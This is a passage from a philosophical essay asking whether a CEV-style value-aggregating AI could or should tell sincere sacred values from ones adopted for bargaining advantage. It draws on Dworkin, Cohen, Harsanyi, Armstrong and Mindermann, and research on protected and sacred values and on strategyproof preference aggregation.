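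Choosing so freely also has a drawback for Ana. De Marco and Cyr mention a suggestion by Michael McKenna, who thinks that people like Sally are fully responsible for what they do after the manipulation. He adds that an ordinary person, unlike them, can also be responsible for the character she acts from. Ana built this part of her character, so if it burdens other people, it would be hard for her to blame bad luck.

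### Louis and the claret

Whether Ana's reverence is her own matters for some purposes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Autonomy in Moral and Political Philosophy* (2003) describes autonomy as a barrier to paternalism, or interfering with people for their own good. If Ana's reverence is autonomous, the AI shouldn't remove it for her own sake. In *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective* (2015), Colburn proposes that authentic preferences are the ones whose satisfaction makes our lives go well. Satisfying Ana's reverence might then be good for her, but neither point settles what Ben owes her.

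The philosopher Ronald Dworkin took up a similar question in 1981, while arguing against the view that justice requires equal welfare for everyone. He imagined a society that had achieved equal welfare, in which a man named Louis deliberately cultivates an expensive taste, perhaps for plovers' eggs and old claret. Louis then gets less satisfaction than other people from the same income, so the society would have to give him more money and everyone else less to restore equality. Dworkin thought Louis was free to pursue a life he considered better, but had to pay for it out of his own fair share.

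The comparison with Ana is closer than it looks, because a rule of equal welfare would give her the same share as Nash's rule if we measure welfare by how much each party gains over no deal. After her conversion, Ana gains *x* − 70 from a share of *x*, and Ben gains 100 − *x*. These gains are equal when *x* is 85, which is also her share under Nash's rule. Before her conversion, both rules gave her 50.

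By this measure, each party's gain has fallen from 50 to 15, so Ana seems to have harmed herself along with Ben. Kaplow (2006) notes in *Choosing Expensive Tastes* that choosing an expensive taste looks irrational at first, and that people's reasons for choosing one could affect how much it should count. Dworkin supposed that Louis was trying to make his life better in some way other than increasing his welfare. Ana's reason was that she counted in hectares and stood to gain 35. If Louis isn't entitled to extra resources from other people for an honest attempt to live well, Ana has an even weaker claim to extra land from Ben.

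In *On the Currency of Egalitarian Justice*, Cohen (1989) agrees that Louis should get nothing extra, but for a different reason. Dworkin concluded that justice should equalize resources and let people bear the costs of their own preferences. Cohen thinks the important distinction is between choice and luck. For example, if a man shops at Fortnum's, an expensive London grocer, because he can't be bothered to walk to the street market, making other people pay for it would be exploitation. Someone who needs costly kidney dialysis, however, has been unlucky. Cohen thinks tastes can be a matter of bad luck too, and criticizes Dworkin for penalizing people whose expensive tastes are not their fault.

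In the valley, Dworkin's view would leave all three reverent women with 50 hectares. Cohen's view would leave the convert and the settled convert with 50, since they chose their reverence, but Cara might keep her claim to 85. Cohen's distinction therefore gives a reason to treat the settled convert differently from Cara, even though the settled convert's value is no less her own.

However, Cohen's distinction draws the line at choice, and many people choose their values for good reasons. Suppose Dina came to the valley at thirty with no interest in land, studied the local religion for years and converted because she found it convincing. She chose her reverence at least as deliberately as Ana did, so the distinction would give her 50 hectares as well. It would also do nothing about the scheming grandmother, because Cara didn't choose what she was taught. Families could still raise their children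 to hold demanding values, and Ben, who is at least as unlucky as Cara, would lose out.

Cohen later changed his mind about some cases like Dina's. Knight (2009) reports that Cohen came to think some chosen tastes deserve compensation. Knight also discusses tastes that rest on a judgment about what is valuable. He agrees that harsh treatment of people with such tastes may be unjust, but argues that Cohen's new position either makes arbitrary distinctions or comes close to equal welfare. An exemption for values that rest on judgment is hard to limit. It would help Dina, but the settled convert also judges the valley worth protecting, so she could claim the exemption and get her 85 hectares back.

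T. M. Scanlon doubts that choice is what matters. On his view, as Cohen presents it, expensive tastes that people chose have no claim on others because such tastes are peripheral or idiosyncratic. The choice shows only that people might not have had those tastes. Scanlon's best-known example, from 1975, is a man who would go without decent food to build a monument to his god. His willingness to do this doesn't give him as strong a claim to help with the monument as he would have to help in getting enough to eat. Cara's sincerity wouldn't settle her case either, especially if Ben needed more than 15 hectares to feed his family.

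### Why a sacred valley is not a taste for claret

Dworkin allowed that a craving could count as a handicap if the person wished she didn't have it. Someone who identifies with her taste can't ask for compensation on that ground, because she wouldn't want to be without it. Her endorsement is therefore a reason for her to bear the taste's cost, whereas in CEV endorsing a value is a reason for the AI to count it.

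If the settled convert says that her reverence is truly hers and that she would never give it up, she can't easily also present it as a misfortune for which Ben should compensate her. The reverence of the convert who hopes to lose it looks more like a craving, but she took it on to get the extra land, so she can hardly ask for that land as compensation.

Cara might object to the comparison with Louis. He wants claret because he enjoys it, and if someone offered him a pill that made cheap wine taste just as good, he might take it. Cara would be horrified by a pill that stopped her caring about the graves. She asks Ben to respect them because she thinks the dead deserve it, not because her life would be less pleasant if he didn't.

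This is a different kind of claim, and it depends more on the graves than on Cara. If the dead deserve protection, they deserve it whether Cara, Dina or Ana speaks for them, and whatever brought her to the valley. Both the origin of her value and her threshold would then be irrelevant. Suppose the graves and shrines occupy five hectares. Ben could agree never to plow those five and still farm half the valley. Cara's claim about the dead gives no obvious reason to award her the 35 additional hectares of ordinary farmland that she gets under the bargaining rule.

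Cara may reply that the fields are sacred too and that dividing them is itself a desecration. If so, giving her 50 hectares is worse by her own values than no deal, and the AI would be imposing it on her in the name of fairness. On Dworkin's view, sincere people should accept this whenever their convictions would take up more than a fair share. This removes Ana's reward for converting, but only by also denying Cara what she would have gained from the same value.

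Louis also depends on a society that has decided to top up his income, whereas Ana seems to need only Ben's signature. Ben accepts 15 hectares because he would otherwise get nothing, whether or not he owes her anything. But Ana can leave him with nothing because of the rule the AI follows when talks fail. The AI's designers chose that rule, just as Louis's society chose to equalize welfare, and Ben can ask them why her refusal should count for so much.

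### Rules that ignore sincerity

A designer could exclude certain preferences for their content, without asking about their origins. The economist John Harsanyi does this in *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour*. In his version of utilitarianism, society should maximize the sum or average of people's utilities, which measure how strongly they prefer one outcome to another. He corrects these preferences for factual and logical mistakes, then excludes antisocial ones such as sadism, envy, resentment and malice. A sadistic preference would get no weight even if it were sincere and survived full information, so nobody would gain by becoming a sincere sadist.

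Adding up utilities also changes which values are worth acquiring. Ana's gain and Ben's always add up to 30, because (*x* − 70) + (100 − *x*) is 30 for every *x*, so her threshold no longer favors 85 hectares over 50. But if she comes to care twice as much about each hectare, the total becomes

2(*x* − 70) + (100 − *x*) = *x* − 40,

which is greatest when she gets the whole valley. Harsanyi thinks society should give priority to intensely felt desires, and he treats willingness to take large risks as evidence of intensity. He mentions someone who risked his life to escape a despotic government and get a university education. A convert who really had come to care twice as much would take such risks too.

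In *A problem with the most recently published version of CEV*, Cederborg deals with the fanatics in his example by proposing a rule based on whom a preference is about. If a preference is about Steve, the AI ignores it unless it counts as concern for Steve's well-being or Steve would approve of the AI taking it into account. The same rule protects everyone else. The heretics would never approve of the fanatics' wish to punish them, so the fanatics can no longer use the threat of punishment to make the heretics give in.

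This rule may handle the fanatics better than Harsanyi's exclusion does. A fanatic might bear the heretics no ill will and believe, with real sorrow, that justice demands their torment. It isn't obvious that this is malice, but it is certainly a preference about the heretics. In the valley, the two rules give these results:

| Preference | Harsanyi's exclusion | Cederborg's rule |
|---|---|---|
| Ana or Cara: "I won't accept less than 70 hectares of a sacred valley" | Counts | Counts |
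| Ana or Cara: "Ben must have no more than 30 hectares" | Counts, unless it comes from ill will | Ignored, unless Ben approves |
| Cara: "Only people who honor the dead should own this land" | Counts | Ignored, if it is about Ben |
| Ana: "I find a ruined valley more beautiful than a farmed one" | Counts | Probably counts |
| Ben: "I won't give extra land to people who convert for advantage" | Ignored, if it is resentment | Ignored, unless Ana approves |

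Neither rule stops Ana from profiting from her reverence, because her reverence isn't malicious and it concerns the land. Cederborg's rule also depends heavily on how people describe what they want. With only 100 hectares to divide, insisting on at least 70 for oneself rules out the same divisions as insisting that Ben get at most 30. Only the second is plainly a preference about Ben, so a person choosing a value for its advantages would choose one about land.

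Cara, meanwhile, might lose a sincere value. If her grandmother taught her that only those who honor the dead should own burial ground, that conviction is partly about Ben, and he is unlikely to approve of it. Cederborg could reasonably answer that nobody should be able to impose such a condition on Ben against his will. But that answer would apply to Cara just as it applied to Ana, so the rule would protect Ben from both, regardless of how each acquired her value.

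Neither rule handles the ruined valley well. Under the random dictator, Ana gained 25 hectares by coming to prefer ruin to ownership. Harsanyi's rule excludes ill will, so it would not exclude that preference if she acquired it as an artistic taste, with no wish to hurt Ben. Cederborg's rule could stop her if every preference that seriously affects Ben counted as being about Ben. But almost any preference about how to divide the valley affects Ben seriously, so he could then veto nearly everything Ana wanted, and she could do the same to him.

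Both rules could also remove Ben's defense against strategic converts by discounting his refusal to reward them. Harsanyi might exclude this refusal as resentment, although Ben could hold it calmly as a principle of fairness. Cederborg's rule would ignore it because it is about Ana, doesn't express concern for her well-being, and won't get her approval.

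## Whether a procedure could tell sincere values from strategic ones

Rules based only on the content of a preference can't treat Ana and Cara differently. A designer who wants to honor Cara's claim and refuse Ana's has to tell the two apart, and watching them bargain won't be enough. If Ben offers 60 hectares, the resolver, both converts and Cara all turn him down, and so does the bluffer if she expects him to raise his offer.

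### What behavior leaves open

Watching them for longer would help a little, since the bluffer will take 60 hectares once she believes it is Ben's last offer. But Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that even perfect knowledge of someone's behavior doesn't reveal what she wants. They describe a person with two parts. Her reward function *R* scores each action in each situation, and her planner *p* turns those scores into behavior. All her skill and all her biases belong to the planner. An observer sees only her policy π, meaning what she would do in every situation, and has to find a planner and a reward function that together produce it:

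*p*(*R*) = π.

The difficulty is that every reward function fits. Whatever *R* an observer proposes, there is a planner that ignores *R* and produces π anyway, so behavior alone rules out no account of what the person wants. Ana's refusal of 60 hectares, for example, fits all of these:

| What Ana wants | How she plans |
|---|---|
| To keep the valley whole | Well |
| As much land as she can get | By a fixed policy of refusing less than 70 hectares, even when it costs her |
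| Nothing | By reflex, with no aim at all |
| To see the valley broken up | As badly as possible, always choosing what she likes least |

Nobody would believe the last two explanations, but Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that preferring the simplest explanation doesn't rule them out. They measure an explanation's complexity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Any explanation has to contain enough information to generate Ana's behavior, and the one in which she wants nothing contains hardly anything else, so it is among the simplest. The one in which she plans as badly as possible reverses both parts of the first explanation, which takes very little extra code. Preferring simpler explanations therefore can't distinguish a person's wants from their exact opposite.

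Armstrong and Mindermann also argue, without proving it, that the explanation we would accept is more complex than the absurd ones. It has to include the details of human bias, such as why an irrelevant number seems to affect what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay for wine.

People still judge one another's motives every day, and they often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people share "normative assumptions" about what others are likely to want and what counts as roughly rational, and that they could not have learned these from any amount of observation. One answer to the theorem is to give such assumptions to the AI. Their paper describes an early attempt, in which a program starts by treating people as rational apart from random errors, then adjusts its model of their planning to fit their systematic mistakes.

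Assuming that people are nearly rational could favor the resolver in the valley case. If she refuses a final offer of 60 hectares out of loyalty to her resolution, she acts against her own interest. A program built on this assumption may well infer that she reveres the valley, and then allot her 85 hectares instead of 50.

Ana's behavior also doesn't show whether her conversion gave her a new value at all. Armstrong and Mindermann consider a person whose conduct changes after propaganda, drugs or brain surgery. She may now want something different and pursue it sensibly, or she may want what she always wanted, but somebody has overridden her ability to pursue it. Both accounts fit everything she does before and after the change, and both also fit Ana's years of festivals.

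### Alice's poker hand

CEV's AI would have more evidence than Ana's behavior, because it would work from a detailed model of her mind. Armstrong and Mindermann use a poker game to show how this could help. Alice holds a full house, which only four tens would beat, and Bob has been playing as if he had them. She calls his bet. Perhaps she wants the money and has calculated from the cards that she will probably win. Or perhaps she wants Bob, hopes to flatter him by losing, and has judged from his confidence that he will win.

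Alice makes the same call in both cases but reasons differently. In one, she estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above half. In the other, she estimates it from Bob's manner and calls if it is below half. Anyone who could read her reasoning as a computer program could easily tell the two cases apart.

The example is easy because the program's parts are labeled with names such as "board" and "Bob's behavior". A brain has no such labels, so the AI would have to work out which activity in Ana's head was a thought about graves and which was a thought about hectares. Armstrong and Mindermann regard this as a serious problem. We can assume, in CEV's favor, that the AI can solve it.

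### Three tests on a model of Ana

The AI could remove the advantage by modeling Ana in a world where she knows that a threshold brings no extra land. Only the bluffer and the resolver would fail immediately. But the convert would have no further reason to attend festivals and could let her reverence fade, so she might fail a year later. The designer would therefore have to decide how long to run the test. The settled convert would pass however long it ran, because her value has become fixed.

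The AI could instead trace the value's history by modeling how Ana would have turned out if nobody had ever rewarded reverence. Neither convert would have gone to a festival, while Cara would still have had her grandmother. This is the only one of the three tests that distinguishes the settled convert from Cara. But the AI would also classify Cara as sincere if she had lost her reverence and was now bluffing. The result also depends on how far back the AI removes the reward. If Cara's ancestors kept their reverence because it gained them land, removing that gain might remove her reverence too.

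The remaining test is for the AI to look for what sustains the value now, meaning the thoughts and feelings without which it would fade. It would find that the convert's awe depends on the shrines, but that she works to maintain it for the sake of the land. It would find that only the graves and shrines sustain the settled convert's value, as they do Cara's.

| | If the advantage disappears | If nobody had ever rewarded the value | What sustains it now |
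|---|---|---|---|
| Bluffer | Drops her demand | Never makes it | The prospect of land |
| Resolver | Tries to get out of her resolution | Never makes it | A bet or a vow |
| Convert | Still reveres the valley, but may stop in time | Never converts | The shrines, plus effort made for the land |
| Settled convert | Still reveres the valley | Never converts | The graves and shrines |
| Cara | Still reveres the valley | Reveres it anyway | The graves and shrines |

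The tests work well here because Cara's case is simple. Suppose instead that she belongs to a community of two hundred people who look after the graves. Their neighbors respect them for it, the council consults them, the school teaches their songs, and young people have a reason to stay. If the AI modeled two generations of the community without these advantages, perhaps nobody would remember the songs. The community's reverence would then look strategic, although nobody in it had ever thought about bargaining.

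A designer could reply that the AI should remove only the extra hectares and leave the respect. That restriction is sensible but may be hard to apply, because neighbors show their respect partly by taking the community's land claims seriously. A large religious majority would also have an easier time than this community, because its members enjoy so much standing that a designer might not think of it as an advantage to remove.

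Mixed motives cause another problem for a test of what sustains a value now. Suppose Cara's reverence depends on both her love of the graves and her neighbors' respect. Removing the respect would end her reverence, so she fails the test. Ana also loves the graves, but she hopes to gain land too, and either motive would be enough to sustain her reverence. Removing the hope changes nothing, so she passes, even though she would have kept visiting the shrines for the land alone. The AI could check for this by also testing what happens if she loses her love of the graves but keeps her hope of land. But the same check might count against a sincere priest who, if he lost his faith, would stay in his job for the house.

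### Questioning people about what they won't trade

Some people say that no benefit, however great, could justify certain acts, such as cutting down an old-growth forest or buying clothes from a factory that employs children. Baron and Leshner (2000) call the values behind such claims protected, and in *How Serious Are Expressions of Protected Values?* they asked whether people maintain these claims when questioned.

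In one of the seven experiments, 63 people answered questions about protected values online. Some then had to try to think of a benefit that would justify breaking each value, and everyone answered again. Among participants who did this for half of the items, the share of protected values fell from 48% to 34% on those items. It hardly changed on the others (46% to 47%), so people didn't apply the lesson to values they hadn't thought about.

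An earlier experiment had a weaker result. The overall share of protected values fell from 57% to 54%, which was not significant. Participants gave up 40% of the challenged values for which they found a counterexample, but they found one only about a third of the time. Some of their other values also became protected in the meantime.

People also made exceptions when the risk was small. Baron and Leshner asked participants to decide whether to approve a genetically engineered wheat that might kill some people or drive wild species to extinction. When participants had said that only a complete absence of harm would be acceptable, they still approved the wheat in 43% of cases where the benefit was certain and the chance of harm was one in ten million. When the chance of harm was one in ten, they approved it in only 7.5% of cases.

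Baron and Leshner call protected values "strong opinions, weakly held", but they don't conclude that people were pretending. Someone can honestly say that nothing would justify cutting down a forest if she hasn't considered whether a cure for malaria would. So a value that weakens under questioning may have been sincere but unexamined. A designer who took firmness under questioning as a sign of sincerity might therefore trust the settled convert, who has years of practice, more than Cara.

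### Standing on principle when one can afford to

In *The Reality and Myth of Sacred Issues in Negotiations*, Tenbrunsel, Wade-Benzoni and colleagues (2009) tested whether people treat an issue as sacred only when it suits them. They had 212 business students negotiate in pairs over four groves of trees. One student in each pair represented a logging company, and the other a Native American tribe that held the land sacred. Beforehand, some students wrote as passionately as they could about the principles at stake, while the others described how they planned to negotiate.

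If talks failed, the dispute would go to court. In some pairs, each side believed it had only a 25% chance of losing there. Of these, 21% of the pairs that had written about principles failed to reach a deal, compared with 4% of the rest. In the other pairs, each side believed it had a 75% chance of losing. None of the pairs in this group that had written about principles failed to reach a deal, compared with 8% of the rest, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

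Tenbrunsel and colleagues call such issues "pseudo-sacred", meaning that people treat them as sacred under some conditions and trade them under others. They distinguish this from claiming sacredness as a tactic, but they didn't test whether anyone was sincere. The students were playing parts in a negotiation course, with a score sheet that listed what each grove was worth.

The score sheet shows why a sincere defender of the trees might behave this way. The tribe lost 200 points by going to court and another 3,200 if it lost the case. The expected loss from refusing a deal was therefore 200 + 0.25 × 3,200 = 1,000 points when the chance of losing the case was 25%, and 2,600 points when it was 75%. Each grove the tribe let the loggers clear lost it 800 points. Someone who cared only about the trees would therefore give up at most one grove in the first case and as many as three in the second,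 even though she was equally devoted to the trees in both.

The same applies in the valley. Suppose Ben would get everything if talks failed and would bulldoze the shrines. Cara might then accept 20 hectares to save them, even if her refusal of 60 in the original bargain was sincere. An AI that saw both choices would be wrong to conclude that she had been bluffing. To test her sincerity, it would have to remove an advantage without changing what would happen to the shrines if she refused.

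### Sacred values in the brain scanner

Brain imaging might seem closer to what CEV's AI would do. In *The price of your soul*, Berns, Bell and colleagues (2012) studied 43 adults and scanned 32 of them. Participants read 124 statements one at a time, ranging from "You are a Pepsi drinker" to statements about God and killing, then chose one statement from each of 62 opposing pairs. After the scan, they could name a price between $1 and $100 for signing a document that said the opposite of what they had chosen, or refuse to sell. The researchers classed the values a participant refused to sell as sacred to her.

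Participants put a price on 59% of their choices on average, with individuals ranging from 8% to 100%. Statements that they later refused to sell had produced more activity in the left temporoparietal junction and left ventrolateral prefrontal cortex, regions that earlier research had linked to judging right and wrong and to recalling rules. Statements that they were willing to sell had produced more activity in parts of the parietal cortex that other studies connect with weighing costs and benefits. In a follow-up survey 6 to 14 months later, participants made the same choice for 96% of their sacred values.

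Berns and colleagues conclude that people process sacred values as rules rather than by calculating consequences. If that is right, the scanner can distinguish values people treat as rules from values they would trade, but it can't distinguish Cara from the settled convert, since both would refuse to sell. It might also group the resolver with them, because "never accept less than 70 hectares" is a rule too.

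The findings are also averages over a group of people and many statements, so they don't show that a scan could identify one person's sacred value. Refusing to sell any one of the 62 items cost a participant less than two dollars, because the researchers paid her the average over all her items.

*Neuroimaging 'will to fight' for sacred values* later scanned supporters of an associate of Al Qaeda while they rated their willingness to fight and die for various values. Activity was lower for sacred values in several regions, including the inferior frontal gyrus, which overlaps the prefrontal area where Berns and colleagues had found higher activity. The two experiments used different tasks, so the results needn't conflict, but they don't give an AI a single sign of sacredness to look for. *Prestige, Pride, and Belief*, a review of research on status and polarization, warns that studies of this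 kind choose participants for their extreme views, which makes it risky to apply the results to other people.

### Rules under which lying doesn't pay

A designer might try to avoid judging sincerity by choosing a strategyproof rule, under which each person does at least as well by reporting her values truthfully as by misreporting them, whatever everyone else does. In *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues (2025) study such rules for a common way of training AI systems, in which people compare pairs of outputs and the system learns what they prefer.

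One study shows that two existing methods for combining different people's preferences are not strategyproof. With one of them, a single strategic person can make the result almost arbitrarily bad for the group. In the study's example, she disagrees with everyone else and exaggerates her preference about a feature that nobody, including her, cares about.

Kleine Buening and colleagues treat people's true preferences as given and try to prevent only false reports. But a fully strategyproof rule would also stop Ana from gaining by converting, even though her report would then be true. Suppose she starts with values *v*, comes to hold values *w*, and reports *w* honestly. She gets the same outcome as if she had kept *v* and falsely reported *w*. Because the rule is strategyproof, that outcome is no better, judged by her original values *v*, than the one she would have got by reporting *v*.

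CEV prevents lying by a different method, which doesn't have this effect. The AI reads Ana's mind, so she can't deceive it, but it may then apply a rule that isn't strategyproof. Nash's rule isn't strategyproof, because a bluffer would get 85 hectares if the AI believed her. Mind reading prevents bluffing but doesn't stop people from converting. It may even encourage them to convert, because those who would otherwise have bluffed now have to change their values to get the extra land.

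Strategyproof rules would be an attractive alternative if they didn't risk losing so much of the possible benefit. Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, without further assumptions, any strategyproof method for *k* people can produce as little as 1/*k* of the best policy's total benefit. Their proof relies on a voting theorem, which implies that such a method must either follow one fixed person's wishes or always choose between the same two options. Half of the possible benefit might be lost with two people, and nearly all of it with billions.

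They do better by assuming that the AI can adjust each relevant feature of the outcome independently. Their method estimates everyone's preferences and uses the median for each feature, with some caution where the estimates are uncertain. It is approximately strategyproof, so a person can gain only a limited amount by lying. By the argument about *v* and *w*, she can gain no more than that by converting. The result approaches the best policy as the number of people and the amount of data grow.

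Suppose three villagers want to leave 10, 30 and 50 hectares of the valley unplowed. The median is 30. The villager who wants 50 can't raise it by claiming to want 100, or by really coming to want 100. But even if she had always wanted 100 and would give her life for them, she would have no more effect on the median than someone who mildly preferred 35. A median would therefore take away the influence that Yudkowsky wanted his animal-rights activists to have.

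In the original two-person bargain, the simplest strategyproof rule is to give each person 50 hectares regardless of what they want. Ana would then have no reason to lie or convert, but Cara would get a share she considers worse than no deal.

### When people know the test in advance

If a designer keeps a rule that rewards demanding values and adds a test of sincerity, people will prepare for the test. Berns and colleagues gave participants the instructions for their auction only just before it began, so that nobody could plan earlier answers around it. A designer of CEV could hardly do the same, because people would want to know how an AI was going to judge their values before they agreed to let it, and a secret test might leak anyway.

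Suppose Ana can choose between a shallow conversion, which she would be happy to undo, and a deep one, which would make her a settled convert. The shallow conversion is as bad for her as losing 5 hectares, and the deep one is as bad as losing 15. Without a test, both bring her 35 extra hectares, so she prefers the shallow one, with a net gain of 30 instead of 20.

Now suppose the AI tests for sincerity and gives her 50 hectares if she fails. A shallow conversion passes one time in five and a deep one nine times in ten. By her original values, she can expect these net gains:

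shallow: 0.2 × 35 − 5 = 2 hectares

deep: 0.9 × 35 − 15 = 16.5 hectares

The test has made deep conversion the better choice for Ana, but it has also reduced her expected gain and might deter someone who finds conversion harder. To deter Ana, it would have to bring a deep convert's chance of passing below 15/35, or about 43%. If it doesn't, Ben will probably still get only 15 hectares, and Ana will no longer be able to drop her reverence once the bargain is over, which may make her harder for him to deal with for the rest of his life.

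Tracing the history of Ana's value would be harder to beat this way, since a deeper conversion has the same strategic origin as a shallow one. But she could give herself other reasons for being in the valley, such as taking a teaching job there or marrying someone from the village. The AI would then have to work out whether she would have taken the job if reverence had brought no reward, and perhaps she would have if she started early enough.

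### The cost of disbelieving Cara

A stricter test would reject more people who adopted a value for bargaining advantage, but also more sincere people. Suppose 1,000 people hold a demanding value and 100 of them adopted it for advantage. A test that identifies 90% of the strategic people and wrongly rejects 10% of the sincere ones would reject 90 people from each group, so half of the people whose values it discounted would be sincere.

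The two kinds of mistake also affect people differently. If the AI wrongly believes Ana, Ben gets 15 hectares instead of 50, but he is still better off than with no deal. If the AI wrongly disbelieves Cara, she also loses 35 hectares, getting 50 instead of 85, but she ends up worse off than with no deal. On her own scale, her gain of 15 over no deal becomes a loss of 20.

An AI that was unsure whether a person was sincere could compromise, for example by giving her 50 + 35*s* hectares, where *s* is the probability it assigns to her being sincere. But Cara would be worse off than with no deal if she got less than 70 hectares, so this compromise harms her unless *s* is at least 4/7, or about 57%. Letting people refuse the AI's award would protect her, but Ben would get nothing if she refused.

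Designers could also punish people who failed, perhaps by giving them 30 hectares instead of 50. Ana would then have less to gain from even a deep conversion, but any Cara who failed by mistake would be worse off still.

The AI also could not easily make up for a mistake with money. According to Scientific American, Jeremy Ginges and his colleagues found in 2007 that offers of money backfired with Israelis and Palestinians who held sacred values about their conflict, as they later did with Iranians over the nuclear program. If the AI judged Cara's reverence to be a tactic and paid her for the 35 hectares, she might well take the payment as a second insult.

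The mistakes would probably also affect some people more than others. People who have never had to explain their values may waver more easily under questioning, and small communities may depend more on the standing their customs bring them. Adults who changed their religion, as Dina did, have a conversion date that could make an AI suspicious. The settled convert has had years to prepare for this scrutiny, and she knew what the AI would look for.
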